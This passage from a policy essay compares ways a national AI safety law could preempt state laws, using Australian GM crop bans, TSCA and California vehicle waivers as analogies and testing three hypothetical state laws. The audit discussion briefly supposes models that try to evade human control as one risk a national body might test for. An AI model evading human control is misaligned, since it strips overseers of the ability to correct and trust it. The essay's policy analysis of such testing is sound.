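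Waivers are also vulnerable to politics. In May 2025 Congress revoked three of California's waivers, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol cars after 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal agency rules by a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's auditors had concluded that the Act did not cover waivers, according to Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*.

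In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more California waivers, one of them granted in 2009. Federal judge Beryl Howell blocked that attempt on 2 September, but California's challenge to the 2025 revocations was still pending, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). Her opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency* (Howell, 2026) quotes a legislator who supported the original exception because the whole country would benefit from California's more advanced standards.

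Delay can also block a state that needs a federal waiver. In August 2024 California had seven waiver requests pending, the oldest since January 2022, and could not enforce the rules they covered while it waited. An Australian state's crop ban rested on the state's own statute, so federal delay or a change of federal government did not suspend it.

### Three state laws under the four designs

The following three state laws are hypothetical. The first forbids companies to offer anyone under 18 a companion chatbot, an AI product designed to act as a friend or partner. The second requires a developer to pass an outside audit of its protections against catastrophe before releasing a frontier model in the state. The third stops officials from approving new data centres for two years, because residents worry about water and electricity.

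In the table, the ceiling covers any state rule on how companies design, test or offer AI models. The opt-out list covers jobs, schooling, public services, land, water and electricity.

| State law | National ceiling | National floor | Listed grounds | Conditional preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on companion chatbots for minors | Falls | Stands | Falls, unless the list includes children's welfare | Stands until the national body acts on harm to minors |
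| Outside audit before a frontier model's release | Falls | Stands | Falls | Stands until the national body acts on the same catastrophic risks |
| Two-year pause on new data centres | Stands, unless the ceiling also covers infrastructure | Stands | Stands | Stands, unless the national body acts on the same local harms |

The chatbot ban shows that copying Australia's clause too literally could leave some risks unaddressed. That clause excludes health and the environment as grounds for a state ban because Australia's Regulator assesses both. The imagined national body does not assess harm to children, so if the law excluded every kind of safety, nobody would deal with that harm. It would be better to exclude only the risks that the national body examines.

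A federal ceiling limited to AI development could give states a reason to prefer bans to milder rules about how a chatbot behaves. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just how it is worded. He cites a Supreme Court decision that struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because it amounted to an order to slaughterhouses. On that reasoning, a federal bar on regulating development might override a law like Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. A flat ban on serving minors might survive, because a company could comply by checking ages.

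The audit is the hardest case, because it would affect people outside the state. If it took three months, the developer would have to delay the release everywhere or launch only in other states. A national floor would let the state keep requiring the audit indefinitely, while a ceiling would block the requirement even if the national body had not yet tested anything.

Conditional preemption works best for the audit, provided the law defines "the same risk" as narrowly as TSCA does. Suppose the national body tests whether models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not whether they try to evade human control. The state could no longer require an audit for the first two risks, but could still require one for the third. The developer would then have two examiners testing for different risks.

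States would keep the power to pause data centre construction under almost any national AI safety law, since such a law has little to do with water or zoning. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters approved more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American capacity. One state's pause mostly moves construction to another state, but many pauses at once could limit how much AI the whole country can run. That is a reason to give each pause an end date, but a weaker reason to take land-use decisions away from the states, which would still have to supply the water and deal with local residents.

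### Grounds for refusing

Australian states could ban GM crops only on marketing grounds, which gave politicians a reason to disguise their other objections. Europe's longer list of grounds let governments be more honest. An AI opt-out should follow Europe and list the reasons states are likely to have. Most would fall under children's welfare, employment, education, professional licensing, the state's own purchases, or land, water and power. The law should not let a state opt out because it believes the national body misjudged a risk it assessed. A state that believes this needs a way to challenge the finding.

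Any list of permitted reasons invites pretext. A state that distrusted a model could ban it from every workplace and call this a jobs policy. Courts would have trouble stopping it, for the same reason they would have had trouble stopping a GM ban whose supporters all talked about cancer. But a state has less use for a pretext if its real reason is also on the list, or if it can get an answer to its safety evidence. The law can also require a ban's details to fit its stated reason, which would make it hard to defend a jobs policy that exempted every employer except those using one company's model.

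### Places, uses and tests

An opt-out should cover a named use or place and go no further than its purpose requires. South Australia met this standard when it narrowed its GM ban to Kangaroo Island, but its earlier restriction on transporting GM crops went too far. A comparable AI restriction would stop a chatbot's traffic from passing through a state's data centres on its way to users elsewhere.

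The law should also specify whether a city or county may use the opt-out. Australia's clause excludes councils, whereas voters in Maui County had to wait for a court to settle the question.

Research needs an exemption, like the one New South Wales allowed for GM trials. A state that banned companion chatbots for minors could exempt university studies that have an ethics committee's approval and parents' consent. Otherwise the state would struggle to find out whether the ban was justified. The audit law should likewise let outside researchers test a model before the auditor has finished, because the auditor may need their results.

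### Expiry and published evidence

Expiry dates worked best in New South Wales and Victoria, where independent reviews took place at about the time the bans were due to expire. South Australia simply renewed its ban three times. An AI opt-out should therefore lapse after two or three years unless the state parliament votes to renew it after a published review.

The review also needs to start without a presumption for or against the ban. South Australia put the burden of proof on councils that wanted a ban, and Tasmania puts it on opponents of one. Either rule largely decides the result in advance. A reviewer could instead ask whether, on the available evidence, the ban is likely to do more good than harm.

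Preemption can also have an expiry date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June 2026 federal draft would have restricted state laws for three years. An expiry date protects states if the national law proves inadequate, but gives companies less certainty.

Both governments should publish their evidence, so that outsiders can check it as they could check Anderson's estimate. They should also plan how to collect it, because nobody arranged in advance to use the staggered GM bans to study risk. A state that banned companion chatbots could avoid that mistake by surveying teenagers before the ban and again a year later, and by asking a neighbouring state without a ban to run the same survey. The survey should also cover general-purpose chatbots, since some teenagers would switch to them.

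### Who pays for a refusal

Australian states compensated neither the growers who lost income under the GM bans nor Steve Marsh, who lost his organic certification after his state allowed the crop. An AI safety law could specify who bears the costs of an opt-out. The state would pay to enforce its own ban and would compensate companies for money they had already spent under a valid permit, for instance on the foundations of a data centre. It would not have to compensate them for profits they had only hoped to make. Having to pay may make a state consider its reasons more carefully, though it might also lead a poor state to give up a justified ban.

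Under Illinois's law, developers hire and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law also gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. A state could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by collecting a fee from developers and choosing the auditor itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do the checking at first, because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist.

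### A deadline for answering a state's evidence

Australia's Regulator must consider a state's advice on a licence application, but that duty did not lead to an answer when South Australia's agriculture minister compared GM crops to asbestos, years after the canola licences were issued. A national AI law could let a state formally submit evidence that an approved model is dangerous, and require the national body to publish a reasoned answer by a fixed date. If the national body missed the date, the state could restrict the model within its territory until the answer was published. TSCA has a similar rule for when EPA is late in deciding on a waiver during an evaluation.

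TSCA's 110 days would be too long for AI, since Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. Thirty days might be reasonable for ordinary evidence, and a few days for an emergency. Peer review would also be too slow as an entry requirement. The law could instead require enough detail for outside experts to repeat the state's test, and give the national body confidential access if publication would help an attacker.

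A state could abuse this procedure by submitting weak claims about every new model and waiting for officials to miss a deadline. The national body should therefore be able to reject an incomplete claim quickly, with published reasons that a court can review. The state's temporary restriction would give limited protection, since it could not stop a cyberattack from elsewhere. The main benefit of the procedure would be that people in every state could read the national body's answer to the claim.

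### Costs under a floor

A federal floor is the riskiest option for companies, because each state can add different requirements. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary goods that states can regulate piecemeal. In *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance*, it warns that without a federal framework, states will produce more confusing and costly rules.

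The concern is stronger for audit requirements than for publication requirements. Publishing the same safety framework for three states costs little more than publishing it for one. Passing fifty state audits, each with a different method, would be expensive and would take up the time of the few people qualified to do them.

The Clean Air Act suggests a compromise in which a national AI law would let states exceed the national minimum only by adopting one common alternative, word for word. Developers would then face at most two standards. However, states could no longer try several approaches and compare them, and whoever wrote the alternative would have great influence over the other states. Those states would at least have chosen to adopt it, whereas Texans don't choose California's law when a developer follows it everywhere.

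### Weak national bodies

Under a federal ceiling, protection depends on the body that replaces the states. The June 2026 draft would have had the Commerce Department run the system, and Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Even a willing body may start late, as the years without a compulsory GM label showed. Americans for Responsible Innovation would avoid such a gap by leaving states their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong framework.

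Conditional preemption lets states act when the national body does nothing, but it does not protect them if that body acts badly. Under TSCA, a finding that a chemical presents no unreasonable risk displaces state restrictions just as a strict federal rule does. A national AI body that had grown too close to developers could clear a model after a superficial review and so displace the states' laws on it.

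The law would need to define what counts as action by the national body. At a minimum, the body should publish a finding that identifies the model version, the risks the body tested for and the evidence it relied on. States should be able to challenge the finding in court, and a substantial change to the model should suspend the finding's effect on state law until the body has reviewed the model again. Bullock would probably add that the body needs money and technical staff, since he thinks no state can match what a federal agency could do in this field.

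Lawsuits offer some protection if other safeguards fail. TSCA lets people sue over an injury even when EPA has cleared the chemical, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the same rule for AI. But Just Security reports that chatbot developers have fought such claims in court, arguing that chatbots are services rather than products, so product liability law doesn't apply, and that developers owe no duty of care to people who use them for therapy. If the courts agree, residents of a state that has lost the power to restrict a chatbot could also have no legal claim when it harms them.
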